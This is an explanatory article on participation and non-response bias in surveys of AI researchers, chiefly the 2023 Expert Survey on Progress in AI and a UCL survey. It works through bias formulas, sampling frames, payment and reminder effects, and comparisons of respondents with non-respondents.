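# Response and Participation Bias in Expert Surveys and Forecasts about AI

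## What participation bias is and how to calculate it

An expert elicitation is a structured way to collect judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. In elicitations about AI, these people are usually researchers or experienced forecasters. They are asked about things nobody can yet measure, such as when machines will outperform humans at every task or how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction. The organisers send out invitations and publish an average of the responses they receive. Readers then tend to take that average as the view of AI experts in general.

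Participation bias, also known as non-response bias, is the error in a survey's average that arises when the people who answer hold different views, on average, from those who don't. The 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs and which supplies the figures for the examples below, received answers from 15% of the researchers it reached. If the other 85% hold different views on average, the survey's average is wrong by an amount that can't be calculated from the answers alone. Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers could be a poor forecast, because the researchers themselves could be wrong.

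### Where people drop out

Every elicitation has a target population, the people whose views the study claims to describe, and a sampling frame, the list from which the organisers invite people. The two rarely match. "AI researchers" is a loose description, while the 2023 ESPAI list held only authors who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues. An engineer who builds AI systems but publishes nothing could not have been invited, however expert. More people are lost after the list is made. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts below.

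| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | about 21,800 | |
| Authors with an email address | 20,066 | about 1,700 |
| Authors whose address worked | 18,459 | 1,607 |
| People who opened the survey | 3,270 | 15,189 |
| People who answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 |
| People who finished | 2,650 | 128 |

The response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number of eligible people the invitation reached, but studies differ in whom they count. This survey's 2,778 responses are 15.0% of the working addresses, 13.8% of all addresses and about 12.7% of the names. Response rates from two surveys are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of denominator.

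Nearly all the people with working addresses who didn't respond never saw a question. Another 492 opened the survey but left without answering, and may well have been reacting to its content. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that these people could see at most three pages before having to answer something, and that only the third mentioned human extinction.

Unit non-response occurs when an invited person answers no questions at all, as 15,681 people did in the ESPAI example. Item non-response occurs when a participant skips a particular question. It was low in 2023. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, which asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. A question can also have few answers because few people were asked it. The forecast for the full automation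 of labour rests on 774 participants mainly because the organisers put that question to a random fraction of all participants, which adds noise but not bias.

Attrition is the loss of participants before a study ends. They can drop out partway through a survey or, in a panel that returns to the same forecasters every few months, between rounds. In the 2022 ESPAI, 536 of 738 participants (73%) finished the survey, compared with 95% a year later.

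### Why the reason for silence matters

Each invited person has a response propensity, the probability that they will take part. A doctoral student who would welcome the payment might have a propensity of 30%, and the head of a busy laboratory 5%. Unequal propensities are normal, and they bias the results only when they are correlated with the opinions the survey measures.

Non-response is ignorable when it is unrelated to opinion after accounting for known characteristics. For example, women were about two-thirds as common among ESPAI respondents as among non-respondents, and the women who answered generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than the men did. If the decision to answer were unrelated to opinion within each gender, an analyst could remove the resulting bias by weighting women's answers to match their share of everyone invited.

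Non-response is non-ignorable when it depends on opinion even among people with the same known characteristics. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from more immediate problems. Data on their gender, country or citations would not have revealed this motive. Because only twelve people volunteered an explanation, their answers can't show how common the motive is.

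*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025), a paper on US government staff surveys, sets out the causal patterns behind this distinction. If opinion and participation have unrelated causes, the raw average is sound. If some characteristic affects both, weighting by that characteristic can correct the average. But if opinion itself affects participation, post-stratification (weighting groups of respondents to match known population totals) can fail or even add bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) reports that people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overstate volunteering. Ordinary weighting cannot correct this because the overstatement appears within each demographic group.

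### The bias of a mean

The simplest calculation divides the invited people into those who answer and those who do not. Write r for the response rate. The mean of the whole group is then a blend:

whole group's mean = r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × non-respondents' mean

The bias is the respondents' mean minus the whole group's mean. Subtracting the right-hand side from the respondents' mean leaves (1 − r) of the respondents' mean and takes away (1 − r) of the non-respondents' mean, so

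**bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)**

ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave, on average, a 9% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Nobody knows what the nonrespondents would have said. If their mean were 6%, then with a response rate of 15% the bias would be 0.85 × (9 − 6) = 2.55 percentage points. The mean of everyone invited would be 6.45%, so the published figure would be about 40% too high. If the nonrespondents' mean were 12%, the published figure would be 2.55 points too low.

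A low response rate alone therefore does not show that a survey is biased. If respondents and non-respondents have equal means, the bias is zero whatever the response rate, while a survey with a 60% response rate and a ten-point gap between the groups is off by four points, which is worse than the example above. Evidence from real surveys is consistent with this. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, which found very little correlation between non-response rates and measured bias. It also reports that the Pew Research Center compared a quick survey with a 25% response rate to a more rigorous one with 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points on the other seven. This offers only limited reassurance, because half the sample did not respond even to the more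 rigorous survey and might have differed from both sets of respondents.

The response rate still matters because it determines how much of the gap between respondents and non-respondents becomes bias in the result. With a 15% response rate, 85% of the gap does, compared with 20% at an 80% response rate.

### The same bias in terms of propensities

Sorting people into permanent answerers and permanent refusers is a simplification, because a researcher who ignores the invitation one week might accept it the next. The alternative is to give everyone a response propensity. The expected bias is then, to a close approximation,

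**bias = covariance of propensity and opinion ÷ mean propensity**

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if people more likely than average to answer tend to give higher numbers. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits the statistician Jelke Bethlehem with showing in 1988 that the bias depends on this covariance.

In a hypothetical survey, half of the invited researchers are worried about AI and half are relaxed. The worried half have a mean answer of 11% and a response propensity of 20%, compared with 5% and 10% for the relaxed half. The true mean is therefore 8%, and the mean propensity is 15%. The average of propensity times opinion is (0.20 × 11 + 0.10 × 5) ÷ 2 = 1.35, and the product of the two averages is 0.15 × 8 = 1.20. The covariance is the difference, 0.15. Dividing it by the mean propensity of 0.15 gives a bias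 of one percentage point, so the survey's mean is 9%. Non-respondents average about 7.8%, which is 1.2 points below respondents. Multiplying that gap by the non-response rate of 0.85, as in the earlier formula, also gives a bias of about one point.

Suppose the organisers use better payments and more reminders to double everyone's propensity to respond, to 40% among the worried and 20% among the relaxed. The response rate rises from 15% to 30%. The bias is the covariance divided by the response rate, and both have doubled, so the survey still reports 9% when the truth is 8%. This is one reason why response rates predict bias so poorly. Extra effort reduces bias only when it makes the worried and the relaxed more alike in their readiness to answer.

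*Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) explains that the bias depends on the three parts of the covariance: the correlation between propensity and opinion, how widely propensities vary, and how widely opinions vary. If every researcher had the same 15% chance of answering, propensities would not vary, and the 85% nonresponse rate would cause no bias. The correlation also differs from question to question. Enthusiasm for AI might affect who answers a question about timelines differently from who answers one about extinction, so the same survey can be accurate on one question and biased on another.

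### Meng's identity

Propensities are hypothetical, and nobody observes them. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) replaces them with a record of who answered and derives an exact formula.

Let R be 1 for each invited person who answered and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share who answered, which is also the average of R. The respondents' mean equals the average of R × opinion over all invited people, divided by f. Subtracting the true mean leaves the covariance of R and opinion, divided by f. Because R takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The covariance is the correlation ρ (rho) times this quantity times σ (sigma), the standard deviation of opinion among everyone invited. Dividing by f gives

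**error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

The formula follows from algebra and assumes nothing about people's behaviour, except that their answers faithfully report what they think. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when people with higher answers were more likely to respond.

With f = 0.15, the square root is 2.38. The table shows the bias that different correlations would produce, using an illustrative standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

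| Correlation ρ | Gap between respondents' and non-respondents' means | Error in the reported mean | Effective sample size (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 1,765 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 points | 0.7 points | 441 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points | 71 |
| 0.10 | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 18 |

The last column answers a practical question: how large a simple random sample, with everyone in it replying, would have the same typical error? *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the short form:

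**effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²**

At f = 0.15 and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.1765 ÷ 0.0025, or about 71. On those assumptions, the 2,778 answers estimate the mean about as accurately as 71 answers from a random sample would. The standard deviation cancels out, so the guess of 15 points does not affect the result.

The formula no longer contains the number of answers either. If the organisers invited ten times as many researchers, and the response rate and the correlation stayed the same, they would collect 27,780 answers, but the effective size would still be about 71. Reducing the correlation from 0.05 to 0.02 would raise the effective size to 441, slightly more than the 400 they would get by raising the response rate to 50% and leaving the correlation at 0.05.

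Losses this large have occurred in election surveys, which can be checked against the vote count. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for the 60,000 respondents to the 2024 survey. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes were only 12 to 22. These effective sizes come from unweighted data that include people who did not vote, which probably makes them smaller than non-response alone would.

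The correlation of 0.005 can't be compared directly with the 0.05 used in the AI example above, because a given gap in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents produces a much smaller correlation when the survey reaches only a tiny fraction of the population. At a 15% response rate, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an error of 0.12 standard deviations of opinion, while Chooi's effective sizes imply errors of 0.21 to 0.29. So 0.05 is not unreasonably large, but for ESPAI it is still an assumption.

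Researchers also cannot estimate the correlation from the answers alone, because everyone in the data has R equal to 1, and a quantity that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Pollsters can check their estimates against election results, but surveys about AI have no equivalent check. When a predicted milestone arrives, it will show whether the respondents were right, but not what the non-respondents believed in 2023.

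### What a confidence interval leaves out

Participation bias comes from people choosing whether to take part, and a larger sample does not necessarily reduce it. Sampling error, by contrast, is the difference between a sample and its population due to chance in who was selected. It shrinks as the sample grows, and an ordinary confidence interval describes it.

With 2,778 answers and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 0.28 points, and the 95% interval around a mean of 9% runs from roughly 8.4% to 9.6%. The true mean in the earlier example was 6.45%, about nine standard errors lower. Collecting more answers of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centred on 9%. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Chooi found this pattern in the 2024 data. Estimates of Trump's vote missed by more than ten standard errors in states with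 the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the conventional range in Vermont and Wyoming, which had fewer than a hundred respondents each.

The ESPAI organisers wrote to everyone on their list whose address they could find, rather than to a random sample of researchers. But an interval around the mean is calculated as if the 15% who answered were a random sample.

The term "effective sample size" can also refer to Leslie Kish's older measure. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this measure reflects only the precision lost through unequal weights and leaves out any remaining selection bias.

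Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, argue that pollsters should report a total margin of error that includes non-response. By Chooi's account, their approach raised a reported margin from about 3% to about 49%, because it allows for how little is known about the people who did not answer. Few organisers will want to publish such a large margin, but it is a fair measure of what the answers establish without further assumptions.

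### Why a median reacts differently

A few extreme answers can move a mean much more than a median, because the median depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it. If 100 respondents have a mean of 9% and five of them answered 80%, removing those five lowers the mean to 5.3%. The median shifts only two or three places in the ranked answers, and it stays the same if everyone in those places answered 5%. In the ESPAI results, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

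AI Impacts uses this property to argue that its 5% median cannot be the result of people quitting partway or skipping questions. Even if the least worried 5% of participants had dropped out and another 5% had then skipped the later extinction question, the corrected medians would be at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the existing answers, which are both still 5%. The argument works because few people dropped out after starting, so it does not apply to the 85% who never answered.

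Meng's identity still helps with medians, because a median depends on the share of answers above or below a value, and a share is a mean of ones and zeros. Among ESPAI respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The median of everyone invited would be below 5% if fewer than half of them gave such an answer. At a 15% response rate, this would happen if the share among non-respondents was below about 49%, some nine percentage points lower than among respondents. With a smaller gap, the reported median would be exactly right, however far off the mean was.

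## Whom to invite and how to invite them

The formulas above compare the people who answered with everyone the organisers invited. They don't account for experts who were not invited, whose views are missing from the result even if every invited person replies. AI experts have no register like the ones licensing bodies keep for doctors, so organisers have to build their own list, and each way of building one misses different people.

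| Sampling frame | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|
| All recent authors at named conferences or journals | Staff who do not publish, and researchers who publish elsewhere |
| The most-cited researchers | Newcomers, people in small or young subfields, and staff who do not publish |
| Staff of AI companies | Academics, and employees whose names the organisers cannot find |
| People nominated by their peers | Experts outside the nominators' circles |
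| Anyone who has an open link | People who never come across the link, in numbers nobody can count |

### Authors, staff and nominees

ESPAI invites conference authors. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could find from those conferences and four other venues. Because the invitations follow a fixed rule, the organisers can't pick people whose opinions they already know, and outsiders can check the list against the published proceedings.

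Choosing which venues to include still requires judgement. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the list left out FAccT and AIES, which she described as the top venues for AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The choice among general AI venues therefore seems to matter little, but ethics specialists might hold different views.

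O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used a broader list of authors for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They drew it from an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, which they chose because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too. They extracted 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories and wrote to a random sample of 99,516. The list included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and another 20% said "somewhat". Such a broad list suits questions about the attitudes of a whole profession better than questions about the technical frontier.

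Lists of authors leave out the engineers, managers and safety staff at AI companies who publish nothing. Some of them have used systems that outsiders have never seen, so for a forecast of the next two years their absence could matter more than a low response rate among professors. To include them, organisers must either get the companies to cooperate, which lets employers influence who takes part, or search public profiles, which finds only people who advertise their jobs. Even though O'Donovan and colleagues used the broader archive, 77% of the respondents they analysed worked in universities or research organisations. The team expects company researchers to become harder to reach as more of the field moves into firms with reasons to be secretive.

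Citation rankings have the opposite fault to a list of everyone who published last year. They favour long-established researchers, because citations build up over a career. A researcher who joined the field in 2023 could hardly appear on one, however good their recent work. Highly cited people are also harder to recruit, and in ESPAI they responded less often than others.

Nomination works best for narrow subjects, where a general list would include only a few specialists. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wanted ratings of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. They invited first authors and some co-authors of papers they had cited as examples of each area, along with people whom other experts suggested. They later invited 45 more specialists in topics where few had answered. In all, 53 of 515 people took part (10.3%, although the report gives 10.6%).

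This method has its own drawback, because the ranking partly measures how highly each group of specialists regards its own work. The organisers asked people to rate only areas they knew well, and someone who has spent years on a problem presumably considers it worth solving. Of the 53 participants, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable. The top-ranked area had a perfect score for importance, but from only three people.

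### Selection into the field

Forecasts about AI may have the same problem on a larger scale. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about predictions of when AI will match human abilities, and uses "optimists" to mean people who expect this soon. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their temperament or their view of the history of technology. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI. Within AI, those who think human-level machines are close are more likely to work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI researchers would then give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if those people learned as much about AI.

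Differences between the groups matter because the groups do not supply predictions in proportion to their size. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers. A dataset of predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, showed the same imbalance. Of its 41 statements made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

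In that dataset the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than outsiders did. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a probable upper limit on the effect of selection and concludes that the published predictions are too early by "roughly decades".

The mechanism is plausible, but this estimate of its size is weak. Six outsiders are too few to establish a typical outsider's view, and people who make public predictions are self-selected. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could explain the gaps. AGI researchers may give early dates because they know something others don't, in which case correcting for "optimism" would discard real information. Wishful thinking that sets in after people join the field would also produce the same pattern.

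The observed gap in forecasts also can't serve as an upper limit on the selection effect if expertise can push forecasts in either direction, as AI Impacts says it could. For example, if selection made researchers' forecasts 30 years earlier and daily experience of the obstacles made them 10 years later, the observed gap would be only 20 years.

The effect may be smaller on a survey like ESPAI than it was on early AGI enthusiasts. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform people at every task, so most of them probably did not enter the field because of a firm view on that date. News can also change respondents' forecasts a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

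A better test would be to ask students for their forecasts before they choose a specialism and again some years later. Selection would appear as an initial difference between those who went into AI and those who didn't, and learning as a change afterwards. Without such data, nobody can say how many years to add to a survey's answer. Recruiting more AI researchers wouldn't help, since all of them chose the field. If the target population is AI researchers, this selection effect isn't strictly participation bias, but it becomes an error when a reader takes their average as the best estimate that well-informed people in general could make.

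### How ESPAI recruited in 2023

Some of the losses in the previous section's table occurred because invitations never reached people. The organisers looked for email addresses in the authors' papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere, and found them for 92% of the names. Recent graduates and others who had changed employer were probably more likely to have addresses that failed, because university and company accounts often lapse when people leave.

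Before inviting everyone, AI Impacts tested the effect of offering payment. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers put all the addresses in random order. They offered the first 1,003 people $50 for taking part and the next 1,003 nothing. They sent the invitations on 11 October and a reminder two days later. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had a "substantially higher" response rate by 15 October, but their account of the pilot doesn't give either group's rate. AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone, including the people in the unpaid group.

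The organisers chose at random who got the offer, so they had good reason to think that the money caused the difference. The groups were also large enough that a difference between reply rates of 10% and 15%, for example, would have been more than three standard errors.

The pilot was too small to show whether payment changed the survey's results. Those illustrative rates would yield about 100 unpaid and 150 paid answers. With the standard deviation of 15 points used earlier, the two groups' mean probabilities of an extremely bad outcome would have to differ by almost four points to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison also ended after four days, when the unpaid group received the offer too. People in that group who ignored the first invitation but answered after being offered $50 would be especially interesting, because many of them presumably answered for the money. However, they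 had also received more reminders by then, so their answers would be hard to interpret.

The organisers estimated that the survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was generous, but it was worth more to some participants than to others. Participants could generally choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, but in some countries they could only donate. The sum also means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid company researcher. Paying more would not obviously help. The organisers have remarked that an earlier offer of $100 if anything lowered the response rate, though the remark is too brief to show why. Perhaps people suspect fraud when a stranger offers them a large sum. AI Impacts still lists paying some participants much more than $50, and measuring the effect, among the ways it could estimate or reduce bias.

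Everyone on the list received advance notice on 5 or 10 October. The message invited questions, and the organisers discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. The main group got its invitation on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd. The survey closed on the 24th, so anyone away from email for those nine days could not answer.

Reminders seem to have raised response rates considerably. In 2022, AI Impacts tested different logos on the invitation, and the versions drew response rates of 8–9%, compared with about 17% after several reminders. A second or third email might catch a busy researcher at a better moment, but it won't persuade someone who ignores such requests as a rule. Mitchell ignored her invitation, saying she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her with more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and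 people who are keen to have their voices heard.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people could not easily use their views about danger to decide whether to take part. This only partly hid the connection to risk, because the emails gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had attracted a good deal of press.

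AI Impacts thinks recognition had little effect, partly because invitations drew similar response rates whether they carried no logo or various combinations of the Oxford, Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts logos. These trials were informal. The organisers sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the message at the same time and used more of whatever seemed to be working. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied. A MIRI logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten unworried ones, which would leave the response rate unchanged but raise the average level of concern among respondents.

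### Why a higher response rate can make things worse

In 2000 the survey researchers Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed leverage-saliency theory to explain why the same invitation succeeds with one person and fails with another. Each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment, makes a person more or less likely to take part. The direction and size of this effect, which vary from person to person, are the feature's leverage. Its saliency is how prominent the invitation makes it.

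A researcher who worries about AI might answer a survey on catastrophic risk without payment, while a colleague who finds the subject silly might answer only for $50. An invitation headed "the dangers of advanced AI" draws attention to the topic, so people's opinions about it affect who replies. An invitation that leads with the payment gives both researchers a reason to answer. ESPAI's vague description and $50 reward fit this reasoning well, but they can't remove the topic's effect entirely, because "the future of AI progress" still appeals more to people who enjoy thinking about the future.

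The theory helps explain why response rate and bias can change independently. In the hypothetical survey from the previous section, the worried half of the researchers average 11%, the relaxed half 5%, and everyone together 8%. The table adds two ways of recruiting more of these researchers.

| Recruitment | Worried who answer | Relaxed who answer | Response rate | Survey's mean | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
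| Original invitation | 20% | 10% | 15% | 9.0% | 1.0 point |
| Extra appeals that stress AI risk | 40% | 12% | 26% | 9.6% | 1.6 points |
| A payment that attracts mainly the uninterested | 24% | 20% | 22% | 8.3% | 0.3 points |

Appeals that stress risk produce the highest response rate and the largest bias. Payment brings in fewer people but removes most of the bias, because it narrows the gap in willingness to answer between worried researchers and the rest. Real payments may work less well, for example if the worried researchers are poorer or more junior, because the money could then attract them more than the others.

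Mixed effects like these are probably one reason why the 59 studies analyzed in Groves and Peytcheva's *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008) show so little relation between response rates and bias. In *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter of the volume cited earlier, the National Research Council warns that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates. For example, staff who have to meet a response rate target may pursue whoever seems most likely to agree, which raises the rate by adding more people like those who have already responded.

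Reluctant participants may also give worse answers. The National Research Council describes a 2010 analysis by Fricker and Tourangeau of two large US household surveys. They measured quality by skipped questions, rounded figures and inconsistencies, and found that for some variables, people who were less likely to respond gave lower-quality answers. Someone who takes an AI survey only for the money might type 5% or 10% without much thought, so payment could reduce participation bias but add careless answers.

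### Private links, open links and AI-written answers

AI Impacts emailed a private link to each researcher, so the organisers know how many people they invited and can look up those who didn't reply. Private links also limit the influence of enthusiasts. A handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation. If the link had been open, they could have forwarded it to those colleagues.

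Recruitment through personal and professional contacts has a similar weakness. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the recipients were NeurIPS authors, but Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Field puts the response rate at about 10% but calls it uncertain, because it can be calculated precisely only for people who learned of the survey by email.

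Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship, so the overall averages depend partly on how many fellows Field reached. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave a mean of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 among academics, 3.57 in industry and 3.13 for the whole sample. Safety researchers were fewer than one in ten respondents. Without them, the overall mean would have been about 3.3. If they had made up 30% of the sample, it would have been about 2.8, which leans towards disagreement. Field deals with this problem by reporting the groups separately, but people interested in safety may still have been more likely to reply within each group.

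AI agents are another reason to avoid open links, especially for paid surveys. They can now open a web page, read the questions and write plausible answers, including free text. If a survey pays for each response, anyone with an open link could have an agent complete it many times, and the organisers might mistake the result for high turnout. A private link limits this to one response per invited person. But organisers can't tell from the link whether the researcher or an AI assistant filled in the form, and a $50 payment gives busy researchers a reason to delegate it.

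The 2023 ESPAI predates capable agents of this kind, but any new survey has to allow for them. Meng's identity assumes that answers match what respondents think, and an answer from an AI model breaks that assumption even when it is submitted under the right person's name. Weighting would not reveal the problem, because the respondent's country and citations would still be correct. Short follow-up calls to a random sample of participants might catch some cases, but they would take a lot of time and annoy some participants.

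### ESPAI and the University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) also recruited thousands of AI authors by email, but with a different design. They collected responses in the summer of 2024, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reported the first results. AI Impacts has contrasted that survey's 4% response rate with the 15% for its own survey, ESPAI. The two rates have different denominators because only ESPAI's excludes addresses that failed. The percentages below use every address each team emailed as the denominator.

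| | ESPAI 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Reminders | Four or five | Two |
| Time open | 9 days for the main group | About a month |
| Started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. This is close to the 8% that Bao and colleagues got from a similar list of only papers' corresponding authors. ESPAI's rate was about twice the UCL team's by that measure, and about three times as high counting only the responses used in the results. The last row favours ESPAI because ESPAI kept people who answered only part of the survey. The UCL team kept only people who finished and ticked a consent box, and the consent requirement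 removed a fifth of the completed surveys.

ESPAI's higher response rate would not by itself make it much more accurate. By the first formula in the previous section, a three-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would produce a bias of about 2.6 points at a 15% response rate and about 2.9 points at 4.3%. Whether payment, advance notice and a vague topic narrowed ESPAI's gap matters more. They may well have, since an unpaid survey depends more on interest in its subject, but neither survey tested this directly.

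O'Donovan and colleagues in turn object to ESPAI's questions. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of describing their concerns. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey. Their own survey asked respondents for the one thing that most worried them about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. This result is compatible with ESPAI's median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The difference between the two headline results is therefore little evidence of which survey had the more representative sample.

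The UCL team acknowledges that some self-selection is likely but reports no comparison between respondents and nonrespondents. AI Impacts, by contrast, looked up public information on several hundred respondents and several hundred nonrespondents.

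## Comparing those who answered with those who did not

Comparing respondents with non-respondents takes only public sources. University pages, LinkedIn and Google Scholar usually show a researcher's employer, degrees, country and citations.

The organisers draw two random samples, one of respondents and one of non-respondents, because looking up all 18,000 people on a list like ESPAI's would take months. They record the same few facts about everyone in both samples, ideally without knowing who answered, and compare the groups on each trait. Where the groups differ, they check whether respondents with the trait gave different answers from respondents without it.

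### Why a bias needs two links

A trait can bias a survey's average only if it goes with both a different readiness to answer and a different opinion. Suppose that people who share the trait think alike on average, whether or not they answered. The trait then shifts the survey's mean by

**bias from a trait = (share of respondents who have it − share of invited people who have it) × (mean opinion of people with it − mean opinion of people without it)**

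If either bracket is zero, the trait causes no bias, and if either is small, it limits the bias that the other can cause. For example, women made up about one in ten of both groups in the 2023 ESPAI, though their share was smaller among respondents. If they were 6.6% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents, they were about 9.5% of everyone invited, so the first bracket is about −3 percentage points. Even if women's mean probability of an extremely bad outcome were five points below men's, the published mean would be only about 0.15 points too high.

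The second bracket has to be estimated from respondents' answers, so the calculation misses any non-ignorable non-response, such as a difference in opinion between the women who answered and the women who didn't.

### Three surveys of AI authors

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences (21%) responded to the first ESPAI, in 2016. Grace and colleagues looked up 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen non-respondents to compare them. They don't explain why they had more than 352 respondents to look up. The 406 may include people who started the survey but gave no usable answers.

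Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations, against 4,528 for non-respondents, and an average of 8.6 years had passed since they started their doctorates, against 11.1 for non-respondents. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance. The paper calls them small, but that understates the gender difference, since women were about half as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

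Its conclusion that these traits did not cause a large bias has better support. In a regression, gender, citations and seniority had no clear relation to the date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a relation (for gender, the standard error was larger than the estimate). The regression also covered only these dates, not opinions on risk.

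Region showed the opposite pattern. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected them in 74. But people educated in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real, the survey underrepresented people educated in Asia by about three percentage points. Even if everyone else had answered like the North Americans, this would make the published forecast only about 1.3 years too late.

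*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) responded. The team then collected information about the respondents and 446 non-respondents. Respondents had a mean h-index of 14.4, compared with 19.7 for non-respondents. (A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.) Four-fifths of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents. The shares working in industry were almost equal, which is possible because some people work in both. Doctoral students made up 33% of respondents and 20% of non-respondents, but this difference was no longer clear after the analysis adjusted for the other traits.

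The team found no "concerning levels of response bias", and neither academic employment nor citations clearly predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. But the comparison covers all 524 respondents, while the main forecasts come from 296 of them. Most of the others had not answered the forecasting questions, in some cases perhaps because a technical error left questions out of part of the survey. The questionnaire also covered ethics, governance and immigration, so the comparison shows who answered a broad survey about AI rather than who chose to forecast.

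For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using best guesses about their characteristics from public data. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. For citations and region, the comparison is instead with the base rate of response. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

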